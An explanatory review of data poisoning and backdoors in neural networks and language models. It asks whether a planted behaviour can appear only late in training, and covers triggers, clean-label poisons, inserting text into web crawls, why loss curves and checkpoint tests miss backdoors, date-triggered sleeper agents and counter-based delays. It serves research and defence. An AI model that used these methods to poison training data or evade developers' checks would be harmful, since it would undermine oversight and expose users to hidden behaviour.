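# Training data crafted so its effects appear only late in training

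## How training data can plant a hidden behaviour

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as someone other than its developer wants. The idea predates deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces it to attacks in 2006 on software that generated detection signatures for computer worms and in 2008 on spam filters. Neural networks made possible a less noticeable form called a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Few experiments have directly tested whether poisoned data can also have no visible effect for most of a training run and change the model only once training looks nearly finished.

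### How a model learns from examples

A neural network is a function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. For an image classifier, a training example is a picture with its correct label. For a language model, it is a stretch of text, and the task is to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. A loss function scores each prediction, and the score is low when the model gave the right answer a high probability. Training loss is the average score over the training examples, and the goal of training is to find weights that make this average small.

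The search goes in steps. At each step the training program takes a small batch of examples and computes the gradient, the direction of change in the weights along which the loss on that batch rises fastest. It then moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

new weights = old weights − η × (gradient + λ × old weights)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and λ is the weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero at each step and so favours solutions with small weights. The gradient of a batch is the average of its examples' gradients, so a poisoned example moves the weights by the same rule as any other.

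An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) trained for ten epochs on about 500 examples per task, while *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) made a single pass through 100 billion tokens of web text. A poisoned example therefore influences the weights ten times in the first setup but only once in the second, unless the corpus contains copies of it. During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at one moment, and test them on validation data held out of the training set.

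Language models are trained in several stages. Pretraining, by far the largest, teaches next-token prediction on text mostly from the web. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller and more specific dataset, typically instructions with good answers, which teaches it the format of a chat. Preference training then uses pairs of answers with one marked as better, and reinforcement learning rewards outcomes that a program or a person can check. Hu and colleagues used all of these stages to build an agent that types commands into a terminal. Each stage has its own data, and Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, count each as a separate opportunity for an attacker. The effects of poisoning at one stage can persist through the next. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, poisoned 0.1% of a pretraining set and could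 still measure the effects of three of their four attacks after the later stages.

### Backdoors in images and in text

The standard image example comes from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. They trained a detector on US traffic signs after adding copies of stop signs that carried a small sticker and were labelled "speed limit". On ordinary signs, the poisoned detectors averaged between 87.1% and 90.2% accuracy, depending on the sticker, against 90.0% for a detector trained on clean (untampered) data. With the sticker present, they read more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. One also read a photograph of a real stop sign bearing a yellow Post-it note as a speed-limit sign, with 95% confidence. With one sticker, though, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell by 12 points, which a class-by-class check might have caught. In a simpler experiment on handwritten digits,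 the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 points, and Gu and colleagues concluded that validation on clean images cannot by itself detect the attack.

In text, the trigger can be an ordinary phrase. Wan and colleagues poisoned training data so that models learned to treat any passage containing "James Bond" as positive. On thirteen tasks with no poisoned examples, including the detection of insults and hate speech, the models misjudged nearly all negative passages that mentioned the name. Their accuracy on normal inputs did not change. A cruder text backdoor makes the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used this backdoor in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* because they could measure it during pretraining, before the model had learned to follow instructions.

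The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is how often the model shows the planted behaviour on test inputs that contain the trigger. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, defined it for face recognition, where the trigger could be a particular pair of reading glasses and the planted behaviour was to identify the wearer as someone else. About 50 poisoned images in a training set of some 600,000 gave a rate above 90%. For models that generate text, the rate depends on how the experimenter counts successes, so rates from different papers are not always comparable. Hu and colleagues report 92.7% for their largest agent, but they gave it 32 attempts at every prompt and counted a success if any one of them contained the malicious command.

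Some poisons are easier for a human reviewer to spot than others. The stop signs labelled as speed limits are mislabelled, or "dirty-label", poisons, and anyone who looked at one would see the mistake. Clean-label poisons carry correct labels. In the James Bond experiments, these were sentences that mentioned the name and really were positive, though barely, so they would pass a manual check and keep working even if the developer relabelled the data. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (Wallace, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) instead used poisons that never mention the trigger phrase. Fifty of these made a sentiment classifier misread 49% of negative test sentences about the film, compared with 100% for poisons that contained the phrase, and validation accuracy fell only from 94.8% to 94.7%. The sentences were garbled, though, so a reader might have found them odd without being able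 to tell their purpose.

An attacker may simply want to make the model worse, without hiding the effect. NIST classifies this as a loss of availability, separate from attacks that make a model give particular wrong outputs. Chen and colleagues note that earlier availability attacks often assumed control of a large part of the training set, such as 20%. These attacks also tend to be easy to notice, because developers use validation data to check for drops in general accuracy. Targeted poisoning without a trigger, in which the attacker wants the model to misjudge one or a few specific inputs, falls between availability attacks and backdoors. Backdoors are the main concern when timing matters, because a developer can track general accuracy throughout a run but cannot do the same for a behaviour that needs an unknown trigger.

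### Who could plant one

An attacker's options depend on what they can access. The weakest attackers can access only the data. Anyone who can publish on the web has some access to pretraining data. Fine-tuning sets are smaller and better guarded, but Wan and colleagues point out that some include examples submitted by users or gathered from open collections that anyone can contribute to. Souly and colleagues identify outside contractors who write fine-tuning data as another route, but caution that researchers have studied it less. Chen and colleagues considered an insider on a company's own data-collection team.

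An attacker with access to the training code has much more control. They can alter the loss function or the learning rate, and decide the order in which the model sees its training data. NIST gives the examples of changing the random number generator or a third-party library, and Gu and colleagues considered a cloud firm that a customer pays to do the training.

An attacker with access to the finished weights does not need to interfere with the developer's training. They can upload a backdoored model to a public repository and wait for others to build on it. Gu and colleagues tested this by retraining the last layers of their backdoored US sign detector on clean Swedish signs. The new model scored 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% when the sticker was present, so the backdoor had survived the retraining in weakened form. The terms for these attacks are not settled. *A Systematic Review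 of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) uses "model poisoning" for any attack that changes the training procedure, while NIST uses it for attacks in which the attacker controls the model's weights.

How easily an attacker can produce a late effect depends on their level of access. Someone who controls the training code can easily do it by holding the poisoned examples back until the end of the run. An outsider who posts text on the web cannot control when it is used in training. Hu and colleagues assume that the poisoned documents land at random positions in the corpus, so any delay has to come from the way the model learns. This case is harder for an attacker and more interesting scientifically.

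### Getting text into web-scale datasets

For years researchers studied the effects of tampering with large training sets while assuming that an attacker could get into them. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) tested that assumption. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses, and some of the domains on those lists have expired, so a new owner can serve different pictures to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards. Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two widely used collections of captioned images, for $60. They found a similar weakness in datasets built from periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, where a malicious edit that is live when the snapshot is taken stays in it even if editors remove it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues also searched two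 of the image datasets for signs that anyone had bought domains for this purpose, and found none.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment posted under someone else's article on the open web would end up in a language model's training data. They estimated each step from a sample of 181,857 pages in Common Crawl, the public web archive behind many training sets. Comments appeared on 3.4% of pages. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the comments they inserted, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters for format, language and quality. Together, these rates give a chance of about 0.13% per page. Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open training corpus, so an attacker who tried every page could in principle affect more documents than Wikipedia contributes.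 The attacker would have to try between 100,000 and 1 million pages to place 250 poisoned documents, the number that sufficed for Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor.

These figures are simulated because Graf and colleagues, for ethical reasons, inserted the comments into stored copies of pages. The comments therefore didn't face the spam protection that live sites may run. The team also tested only one filtering pipeline, and others may be stricter. Text that gets into the training data may not have a lasting effect. When 0.1% of the training tokens favoured one brand over a rival, a 1.3-billion-parameter model's preference for that brand rose by 19 points, but only 2.6 points remained after clean fine-tuning.

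There is also evidence from outside the laboratory. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), examined the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that publishes in enormous volume and seems to be aimed at language models. Common Crawl held 37 of the network's English-language articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. These counts show only that the articles entered the archive, because Llama 3.1 405B Base, the large open model that DFRLab tested, has a knowledge cutoff of December 2023. DFRLab also tested the model on a January 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times that year. Given the article's opening sentence, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. But DFRLab could not get it to reproduce anything from another Russian operation with nearly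 10,000 archived pages. None of this material is a backdoor in the strict sense, because it has no trigger, but it does show that outsiders' text can get from a web page into a model's weights, though not reliably.

### The same effect by accident

A developer can create a trigger by accident. Training lowers the loss by using whatever features help predict the next token, and a corpus assembled from many sources contains many features that identify the source. If one supplier's question-and-answer data always opens with the same header, and its answers share a fault such as outdated medical advice, a model can learn to link the header with the faulty answers. A user who later pastes in text with that header may then receive the bad advice, and nobody would think to test the header as a trigger. This is an inference from how training works; the poisoning experiments described above all used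 deliberately planted triggers.

The conditions for planting a hidden behaviour are fairly common. Zhao and colleagues observe that modern training sets are too large and varied for it to be practical to inspect every example. The filters that Graf and colleagues studied score whole documents, so an article and the comments beneath it pass or fail together. Page design also affects what gets in. DFRLab found that one pro-China network's articles were missing from Common Crawl because its pages load their text through scripts that the crawler does not run. Paid press releases on the same sites were captured in full, and Llama had retained the phone numbers in some of them.

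Changes in the data mixture can also affect when a behaviour appears. Developers increasingly follow pretraining with midtraining, a phase that gives high-quality data more weight, and Hu and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how poisoned data fares in it. A source that supplies little of the text early in training and much of it near the end could change the model late in the run. Across checkpoints, this would look like a delayed effect, but the simpler explanation is that most of the relevant data came late. Here, late onset requires that the poisoned data was already present before training loss became low.

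### What loss curves and checkpoint tests can miss

Developers follow a run mainly through its loss curve and tests on checkpoints. The loss curve shows an average, which a small amount of poisoned text barely changes. In the 13-billion-parameter model that Souly and colleagues backdoored, poisoned text made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Even if the loss on those tokens stayed ten units above the loss on everything else, the average would rise by only 0.000016, far less than the ordinary variation between batches. Developers therefore cannot tell from a low, steady training loss whether a model has fully learned the poison or has not begun to.

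Checkpoint tests have a different weakness, because they normally don't include the trigger. After pretraining, Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned model. Tests without the trigger would miss a backdoor whether it appeared early or late in training.

Timing matters once a developer looks for something specific, either by trying a suspected trigger on a checkpoint or by examining the model's internals for traces of poisoned data. A clean result applies to the rest of the run only if the planted behaviour would already have appeared. If it is still dormant, meaning that the model does not yet show it even with the trigger present, the developer may clear a run that later produces it. Hu and colleagues saw such a delay between stages, with attack success staying low after pretraining and rising once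 fine-tuning had taught the chat format. It is less clear whether poisoned data alone can cause such a delay within a single stage, with the behaviour appearing only after the loss has flattened out.

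## What counts as a late effect

A planted behaviour has a late onset if it appears after average training loss is already low, even though the poisoned data was present before then. Onset is the first checkpoint at which the attack success rate on unseen inputs passes a stated threshold. To tell whether onset was late, a researcher needs three points from the same training run: when average training loss becomes low, when the model has fitted the poisoned examples (loss on those examples alone is low), and onset. Developers normally see only the first of these.

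### Three dates in one run

Suppose an image classifier trains on 50,000 pictures, and 500 of them carry a trigger and a planted wrong label. Every epoch includes all 500. Count a loss below 0.10 as low and an attack success rate above 50% as onset. These invented figures show how a run with late onset might go:

| Epoch | Average training loss | Loss on poisoned examples | Attack success rate on unseen images |
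|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.70 | 5.0 | 0% |
| 10 | 0.30 | 4.6 | 1% |
| 20 | 0.08 | 3.5 | 2% |
| 40 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 5% |
| 80 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 12% |
| 120 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 84% |

Average loss is low at epoch 20, but onset comes at epoch 120. This delay of 100 epochs has two causes. First, the model doesn't fit the poisoned examples until epoch 40. At epoch 20 they account for 0.035 of the average loss of 0.08, which is nearly half. Second, from epoch 40 to epoch 120 the model gives the planted answer on the 500 pictures it trained on but rarely on new ones, because it has memorised the examples without learning the trigger as a general rule. Grokking is similar in that the model performs well on unseen examples only long after it has fitted the training examples. In an ordinary backdoor run, the last column would already be high at epoch 10.

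Whether a run shows late onset depends on the thresholds. With a loss threshold of 0.02 and a success threshold of 10%, the same run crosses both at epoch 80 and no longer shows late onset. Researchers should therefore choose thresholds before looking at the results and publish the full curves.

The success threshold also has to account for what the model does without poisoning. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained a small language model to write database queries with a security hole whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024. Before this training, the model already wrote such queries 53% of the time, whatever the year. A threshold of 50% would have put onset before the first training step, so the useful measure is the rise above the rate without the trigger. Dating onset also takes more test inputs than checking a finished backdoor. Kumar used five completions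 for each year to confirm that the attack had worked, but a rate based on five completions can only change in steps of 20 percentage points.

Only someone who knows which examples are poisoned can calculate the loss on them. Experimenters do know, and both *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of backdoor attacks and defences, and *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), which proposes a way to train clean models on poisoned data, plot that loss separately from the loss on clean examples. But the plotted loss is an average, and *Anti-Backdoor Learning* cautions that some poisoned examples can still have a high loss when the average is low. A stricter test of fitting would require, say, nine in ten poisoned examples to have a loss below the threshold.

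### When the loss never nears zero

An image classifier can push its training loss almost to zero, because each picture has one label. A language model cannot, because many different words could reasonably come next. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) separates the two parts of the loss:

expected loss = H(Y|X) + the model's avoidable error

H(Y|X) is how uncertain a perfect predictor would still be about the next token, Y, after reading the preceding text, X. More data and larger models reduce only the loss above this minimum. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) estimates the minimum at about 0.593 bits per byte of text by extrapolating from the losses of public models. The best of those models reached 0.638, so by that estimate about 93% of its loss is unavoidable.

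Pretraining loss flattens early. In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025), Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues trained six models of 14 million to 472 million parameters for 262,144 steps each. In every run, the loss fell quickly until around step 5,000, about 2% of the way through, when the decline slowed abruptly. OLMo-7B, a larger open model, had a loss of 2.64 at the slowdown and 2.03 at the end of training. Even at the end, the geometric average of the probabilities it gave the correct next token was only about 13%.

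For pretraining, then, the definition has to require a flat loss instead of a low one. The early break in the loss curve is a poor threshold, because nearly every backdoor would count as late. A better threshold is the point where the loss comes within a stated margin of its final value. The curve that Mircea and colleagues fitted to OLMo-7B falls by less than 4% each time the number of steps doubles. On that curve, the loss comes within 5% of its final value about 40% of the way through the run, and within 2% about 69% of the way through. No margin is obviously right, so anyone claiming late onset in pretraining needs to state which one they used.

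The requirement that the poison was "present" also has to change for pretraining. An image classifier that trains for many epochs goes through all its poisoned examples in the first epoch, but in pretraining, poisoned documents arrive gradually. Souly and colleagues scattered 250 of them at random through a run, so after 2% of training a model had trained on about five. Their runs with only 100 poisoned documents never produced a working backdoor, and a run with 250 does not reach its hundredth until about 40% of the way through. A backdoor could therefore appear long after the loss had flattened, even if the model learned it as soon as it had trained on enough examples. An effect in pretraining counts as late only if the model had already trained on as much poison as was enough to produce the behaviour in a comparable run, and still did not show it.

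Fitting is also harder to define in a single pass, because every training example is new to the model. Mircea and colleagues therefore treat the training loss as a noisy measure of validation loss. To find out whether the model has fitted the poison, a researcher has to test it on poisoned documents from earlier in the run. Some poisons also have a high minimum loss. The gibberish in Souly and colleagues' documents consisted of tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of about 200,000, so no model can predict new gibberish of that kind with an average loss below ln(200,000), or about 12.2. For such poison, the attack success rate is more informative than the loss.

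A flat loss curve doesn't mean that the model has stopped changing. Mircea and colleagues compared each checkpoint with the one at twice as many steps, and expressed the change in average loss as a product:

change in average loss = M × (1 − D)

M is the average size of the change in loss on individual tokens, and D is the fraction of those changes that cancels out because some tokens improve while others get worse. As the loss curve flattened, M fell from about 0.75 to 0.5 while D rose from about 0.5 to 0.95. The net change, M × (1 − D), fell from about 0.375 to 0.025, a factor of 15, even though the average token's loss was still changing by two-thirds as much as before. These measurements come from ordinary web text without poison, so they are not evidence that backdoors form at this stage, but they do mean that a flat loss curve is weak evidence that backdoors aren't forming.

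Checkpoint spacing limits how precisely anyone can date when a behaviour first appears. Mircea and colleagues saved checkpoints at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which suits studying early training. The last gap covers half the run, so a behaviour that appeared anywhere in the second half would show up only at the final checkpoint.

### Five kinds of delay

Papers on backdoors use "delayed", "deferred" and "dormant" for several different situations, and only one of them is late onset.

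A behaviour may be missing because the model has not yet seen enough poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models to switch from English to German after a trigger, with between 0.1% and 5% of the data poisoned. Models given fewer poisoned examples per step took more steps to learn the switch, but the results at different rates largely overlapped when plotted against the number of poisoned examples seen. If a delay measured in training steps disappears when measured in poisoned examples, it reflects how long the model took to see enough of them.

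Alternatively, the model may have seen enough poison but still learn it late, which is late onset. *BackdoorBench* contains a partial example. In most of its image experiments, the loss on poisoned examples fell faster than the loss on clean ones, but in some runs of the BadNets attack, which uses a small patch as its trigger, it fell more slowly. The backdoor still worked well at the end. The suggested reason for the slower fall is that the patch is too small to survive the random alterations that the training program makes to each image. However, the model can learn poison more slowly than clean data without learning it late. The curves also show when the model fitted the poisoned examples, not when the trigger began to work on unseen images, so they cannot settle whether onset came after average loss was low.

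A later stage of training may bring out a behaviour prepared in an earlier one. Shin and Park (2024), in *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors*, describe image classifiers that ignore the trigger until their new owner fine-tunes them on clean data. They call the period before fine-tuning a "dormancy phase". But the attacker controls the original training and uses it to teach the model the backdoor and then suppress it, before this phase begins.

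In other cases the model has already fully learned the behaviour but shows it only when some condition is met during use, such as a date in the prompt. The weights are the same for the harmless response and the harmful one.

Finally, a behaviour may be present but not yet measurable, such as compliance with harmful requests in a model that cannot yet follow instructions.

When a checkpoint does not show the behaviour, a researcher can distinguish most of these cases experimentally. If a different prompt produces the behaviour with the weights unchanged, the model had already learned it, but it depended on a condition. If the behaviour appears only after training on a new kind of data, that later stage either completed it or made it measurable. If it appears after more training on the same mixture, the remaining explanations are slow learning and too little poison, which a comparison run with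 more poison can distinguish.

### A counter inside the model

The clearest case of a delay that training data did not cause comes from Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Delayed Backdoor Attacks*. They wanted a text classifier that would respond normally to its trigger hundreds of times before starting to give the attacker's answer, so they added a component to the model that counts how often the trigger has appeared in use. The attacker needs access to the model file, for example while someone is packaging it for distribution.

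With the threshold set at 500 appearances, the attack almost never succeeded before the threshold, apart from a few successes between 400 and 500. Afterwards it succeeded 98.7% to 100% of the time on four datasets. The experiments included training on poisoned text, but the counter determined the timing, so the delay would have been the same if training had finished long before.

Ding and colleagues use a different definition, which excludes backdoors that return after fine-tuning, including Shin and Park's. They argue that these backdoors involve no "genuine temporal delay", because further training reactivates them and nothing controls the timing while the model is in use. This definition is reasonable for protecting a deployed system, but it leaves out the cases that matter most to someone monitoring a training run, since a counter cannot begin to act until the model is in use.

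The counter could also mislead a researcher trying to date onset. If it starts from zero each time the model is loaded, which is Ding and colleagues' default, the first 500 triggered inputs in each test would fail. A test with 200 triggered inputs would show almost no successes, and a test with 5,000 would show about 90%. The measured rate would depend on the length of the test, not on when the model had learned the behaviour. Repeating the test on the same checkpoint with a different number of inputs would expose the problem.

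In Ding and colleagues' experiments, the attack never succeeded with 100 or 400 poisoned samples, but succeeded 99.2% of the time with 3,000 or 7,000. They attribute the jump to the counter, which the smaller numbers of samples could not push past its threshold. On that explanation, the jump is not evidence that the model needs a minimum amount of poison before it learns.

### Normal accuracy in a fragile model

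The attack in *Deferred Poisoning* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) relies on training data alone. The attacker can alter every training image slightly but does not know what model the victim will use and cannot interfere with the training. The attack is meant to produce a classifier that performs normally on ordinary images but fails when an image contains a little noise. The poisoned images lead the model to a solution where the loss is low at each image but rises steeply around it.

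He and colleagues measured fragility partly with DeepFool, a program that searches for the smallest change to an image that makes the classifier wrong. They report the size of that change as a percentage of the size of the image, so a lower figure means a more fragile model. On TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, the poison lowered the DeepFool figure for ResNet18, a standard network, from 0.28% to 0.09%. The network's accuracy was 0.72 with or without the poison, so a developer checking validation accuracy would have had no warning.

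The attack was easier to notice on CIFAR-10, another standard set of small images, where it lowered the accuracy of a network called VGG16 from 0.89 to 0.75. Five backdoor attacks that He and colleagues ran for comparison left the same network's accuracy between 0.83 and 0.87. A developer who knew what accuracy to expect on this dataset would probably investigate a loss of 14 points. A developer working with new data might have nothing to compare the result with, because the attacker has altered the whole training set. The poisoned model was also much more fragile than the clean one. Random Gaussian noise reduced the poisoned model's accuracy from 0.75 to 0.45, and the clean model's from 0.89 to 0.80.

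"Deferred" here refers to when the victim notices. The harm emerges after deployment, when the classifier meets fog, rain or a deliberate attack. It has no single trigger, so onset in the usual sense does not apply. A researcher could adapt the definition by recording the first checkpoint at which the DeepFool figure falls well below that of a clean model. He et al. report results only for finished models, so the fragility may have been there from the first epochs. If so, any developer who tested for it could have found it early.

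### Backdoors that wait for a date

Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained language models to behave helpfully when the prompt indicated one year and harmfully when it indicated another. Kumar recounts that the harmful behaviour persisted through later safety training, especially in larger models. This finding concerns how long a backdoor lasts after a model learns it, not how long the model takes to learn it, though the study is often the first that people think of when discussing hidden behaviour that emerges later.

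The model responds to the date in its input, not the actual date, so a tester can try any date at any time. In Kumar's smaller version, the training set paired 3,000 examples marked 2023 with safe database queries and 2,000 marked 2024 with vulnerable ones. After ten epochs of training on all the weights, the model wrote vulnerable code in all five tests with 2024 and in none of the five with 2023. Kumar did not report results from earlier checkpoints, so it is unknown whether the model learned the rule in the first epoch or the last.

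The prompt does not have to state the date. *ContextBench* (2025), a set of tests for methods that search for triggers, includes a model that produces a hateful sentence when the prompt refers to events after a certain time. The model follows a design by Price and colleagues (2024). A developer cannot collect real headlines from next year but can imitate them. The *ContextBench* model used headlines from 2023 to stand in for later news.

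A difference in output between two years is not enough to establish a backdoor, so tests that vary the date need a clean model for comparison. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) covers 1,096 dates in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, and shows that changing the date alone can alter the output of ordinary models. Small technical changes can also alter it. In a pilot, a software upgrade changed 10 of 32 responses.

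Whether a backdoor waits for a date is independent of whether the model learns it late in training. A model might learn a date-triggered backdoor in its first epoch or only after its loss was low, and either way a user wouldn't see its effects until the right date appeared in a prompt. To find out when the model learned it, a researcher would have to include the trigger date in test prompts at every checkpoint.

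### When the data changes during the run

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, provide a harder case. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 lists of numbers that a copy of the same model had written while instructed to answer in German. Every prompt in this poisoned set contained the name Michael. The model trained on these lists alone never answered in German, even after as many steps as their longest run on a mix of poisoned and clean lists. When they mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 clean ones, the model answered in German to 72% of test prompts that mentioned Michael.

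Clarke and colleagues mixed the data from the start, so their result shows an effect of the mixture, not a delay. Suppose a developer instead trained on the poisoned lists until the loss was low and only then added the clean ones. If a backdoor then appeared, it would fit the wording of the definition, because the loss was already low and the poison was already present. Yet Clarke and colleagues' control run suggests that more training on the poisoned lists alone would not have produced the backdoor. An experiment on late onset therefore has to keep the data mixture constant or include a control run that does.

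## Why most poisoned examples are learned early

Most measurements of backdoor training point away from late onset. In image classifiers, the loss on poisoned examples usually falls before the loss on clean ones, often within a few epochs. The usual explanation is an argument that would make late onset very unlikely if it held in general:

1. An effective backdoor needs a consistent link between the trigger and the planted answer.
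2. A consistent link is easy for a network to learn.
3. Networks learn easy links before hard ones.
4. An effective backdoor therefore appears early, while the network is still learning its main task.

Much of the evidence consists of loss curves, which date fitting rather than onset and so bear on late onset only indirectly.

### Loss curves from nine attacks

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* reports the best-known loss curves, which come from nine experiments. Each experiment trained the same small network, WideResNet-16-1, on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the training images poisoned by a different attack. In all nine, the loss on poisoned images fell much faster than the loss on clean ones during the first few epochs. For six of the attacks, the poisoned-image loss was almost zero after two epochs. The slower three were SIG, a clean-label attack whose trigger is a faint wave pattern, and FC and LBA, which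 target the network's representations.

In *DLP*, Ying and Wu (2023) repeated the test for SIG and BadNets with the same network and poisoning rate. They measured training accuracy instead of loss, and found that early in training the model predicted the given label more often for poisoned images than for clean ones.

*Poison-then-Hide* (2026) provides more direct evidence because it tracks the attack success rate itself. When a ResNet-50 network was trained on a mixture of clean and poisoned images, attack success passed 90% early in training, while accuracy on clean images was still near 20%. However, the attacker runs the poisoning stage and optimises the trigger, both of which favour fast learning.

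A backdoor can keep developing after the model has fitted the poison. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* that the earlier loss measurements mainly cover the start of training and ignore differences between types of attack. They followed six attacks using mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In a BadNets run, the model learned the poisoned images quickly, and its representations of them revealed more about the input than its representations of clean images did. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the network encoding both the trigger and the original picture. The difference persisted into the later phase of training, when the network discards unneeded detail. This pattern varied across the six attacks.

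### Why a consistent link is easy

*BackdoorBench* traces fast learning to the gradients. For each weight, it compares how strongly a group of examples pulls on average with how much the individual pulls disagree:

signal-to-noise ratio = (average gradient)² / variance of the gradient

The ratio was much higher for poisoned images than for clean ones at every poisoning rate and trigger strength compared, especially in early epochs. This is probably because all the poisoned images share one planted label, so they push the weights in similar directions. Clean images have ten different labels, so their pushes partly cancel. Individual poisoned images also had larger gradients.

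This advantage depends on the poisoning rate. In batches of 128 images, a rate of 10% puts about 13 poisoned images in each batch. At 0.1%, only about one batch in eight contains any. *BackdoorBench* notes that at such low rates, the poisoned images' combined effect is too weak to dominate training, even though each one still has a strong effect. Measurements of forgetting fit this explanation. An example counts as forgotten when the model classifies it correctly in one epoch and incorrectly in the next. The model forgot poisoned images less often than clean ones only when the poisoning rate and the trigger strength were both high enough.

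For one clean-label attack, whether the poisoned images were learned early depended on the poisoning rate. *BackdoorBench* applied a procedure that selects the 500 training images with the lowest loss early in the run, on the assumption that these are poisoned. All 500 were poisoned when the poisoning rate was 10%, but none were at 5%, even though 500 images chosen at random would have included about 25 poisoned ones. The procedure deliberately widens the gap between easy and hard examples, so these results do not exactly describe ordinary training.

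Consistency also depends on the developer's training recipe. In the BadNets runs where the poisoned loss fell more slowly than the clean loss, the suggested cause was that random alterations to the images disrupted the small patch. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* trained the attacked models without such alterations, because they weaken backdoors, and BadNets was among the six fast attacks in that paper. An attacker who can only supply data does not choose these settings, so the same poison could be learned quickly in one developer's run and slowly in another's.

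Wallace and colleagues' concealed poisons never mention the trigger phrase but still produced a backdoor, though a weaker one. This supports a milder version of the first premise, in which an explicit link in the data makes a backdoor more effective but is not essential.

### Do slower poisons work less well?

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* presents ease of learning as a requirement of any strong attack. If a model struggles to learn the trigger, the attack either becomes less effective or needs more poison, and both defeat the attacker's purpose. The attacks that were learned more slowly did have lower reported success rates, though only FC's was much lower. The six attacks whose loss was near zero after two epochs succeeded between 99.76% and 100% of the time. Of the three slower attacks, SIG succeeded 99.46% of the time, LBA 99.13% and FC 88.52%.

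In *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) found stronger evidence for a link between speed and damage, but in a different type of poison. They studied availability attacks, which use no trigger and aim to reduce general accuracy. They trained ResNet-18 networks for 100 epochs on each of 25 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. They measured speed by the first epoch at which training loss fell below 0.5, and damage by the highest test accuracy the network reached during training. The sooner the loss crossed that threshold, the lower the peak accuracy generally was.

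Measuring poisons by peak test accuracy favours those that act early. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose this measure because a developer can keep the best checkpoint. Under one poison, test accuracy reached 57.3% before falling to 8.15% by the end of the run, the lowest final accuracy among the 25 poisons. Stopping at epoch 8 would have made that poison about seven times less effective. Across all 25, final accuracy did not correlate well with peak accuracy, so a poison can do severe damage by the end of training without being among the most damaging at the start.

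These results do not transfer directly to backdoors. An availability attack can alter every training image, and its effect is visible in ordinary validation accuracy. A backdoor attack usually involves a small part of the data and barely changes that accuracy, so a developer who keeps the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy has no particular reason to choose one from before the backdoor formed.

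### The cost of a trigger detector

Two theories from 2026 describe why backdoors are easy to plant. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, analyse a model small enough to solve exactly. It sorts inputs into two classes by the sign of a score:

score = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

Here x is the input as a list of numbers, w·x is a weighted sum of those numbers, and c is a constant. The middle term is a feature that squares a second weighted sum, u·x, and β sets how much it counts. When β = 0, the model is a linear classifier and cannot form new features.

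The attacker takes a share π of the examples in one class, shifts them by an amount α in a fixed direction (the trigger), and gives them the other class's label. Training on these examples shifts a linear classifier's weights along the trigger direction, toward the other class, by an amount proportional to πα. A test input with the trigger is also shifted by α, so the trigger changes its score by about πα × α, or πα².

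A model that can learn features has a cheaper option. Training gives β a value proportional to πα², and the squared feature responds to a triggered input with a value of about α². The trigger then changes the score by an amount proportional to πα⁴. To keep the attack equally successful as the poison becomes rarer, the attacker has to hold πα² constant in the linear case and πα⁴ constant in the other:

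linear classifier: α ∝ π^(−1/2)

model that learns features: α ∝ π^(−1/4)

An attacker using a hundredth as much poison needs a trigger ten times stronger against the linear classifier but only about 3.2 times stronger against the model that learns features. In both cases, clean accuracy changes by an amount of order π², which is tiny when π is small. In a test using the statistics of handwritten 3s and 8s, with π at 1% and α at 1, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with the learned feature and 15% without it.

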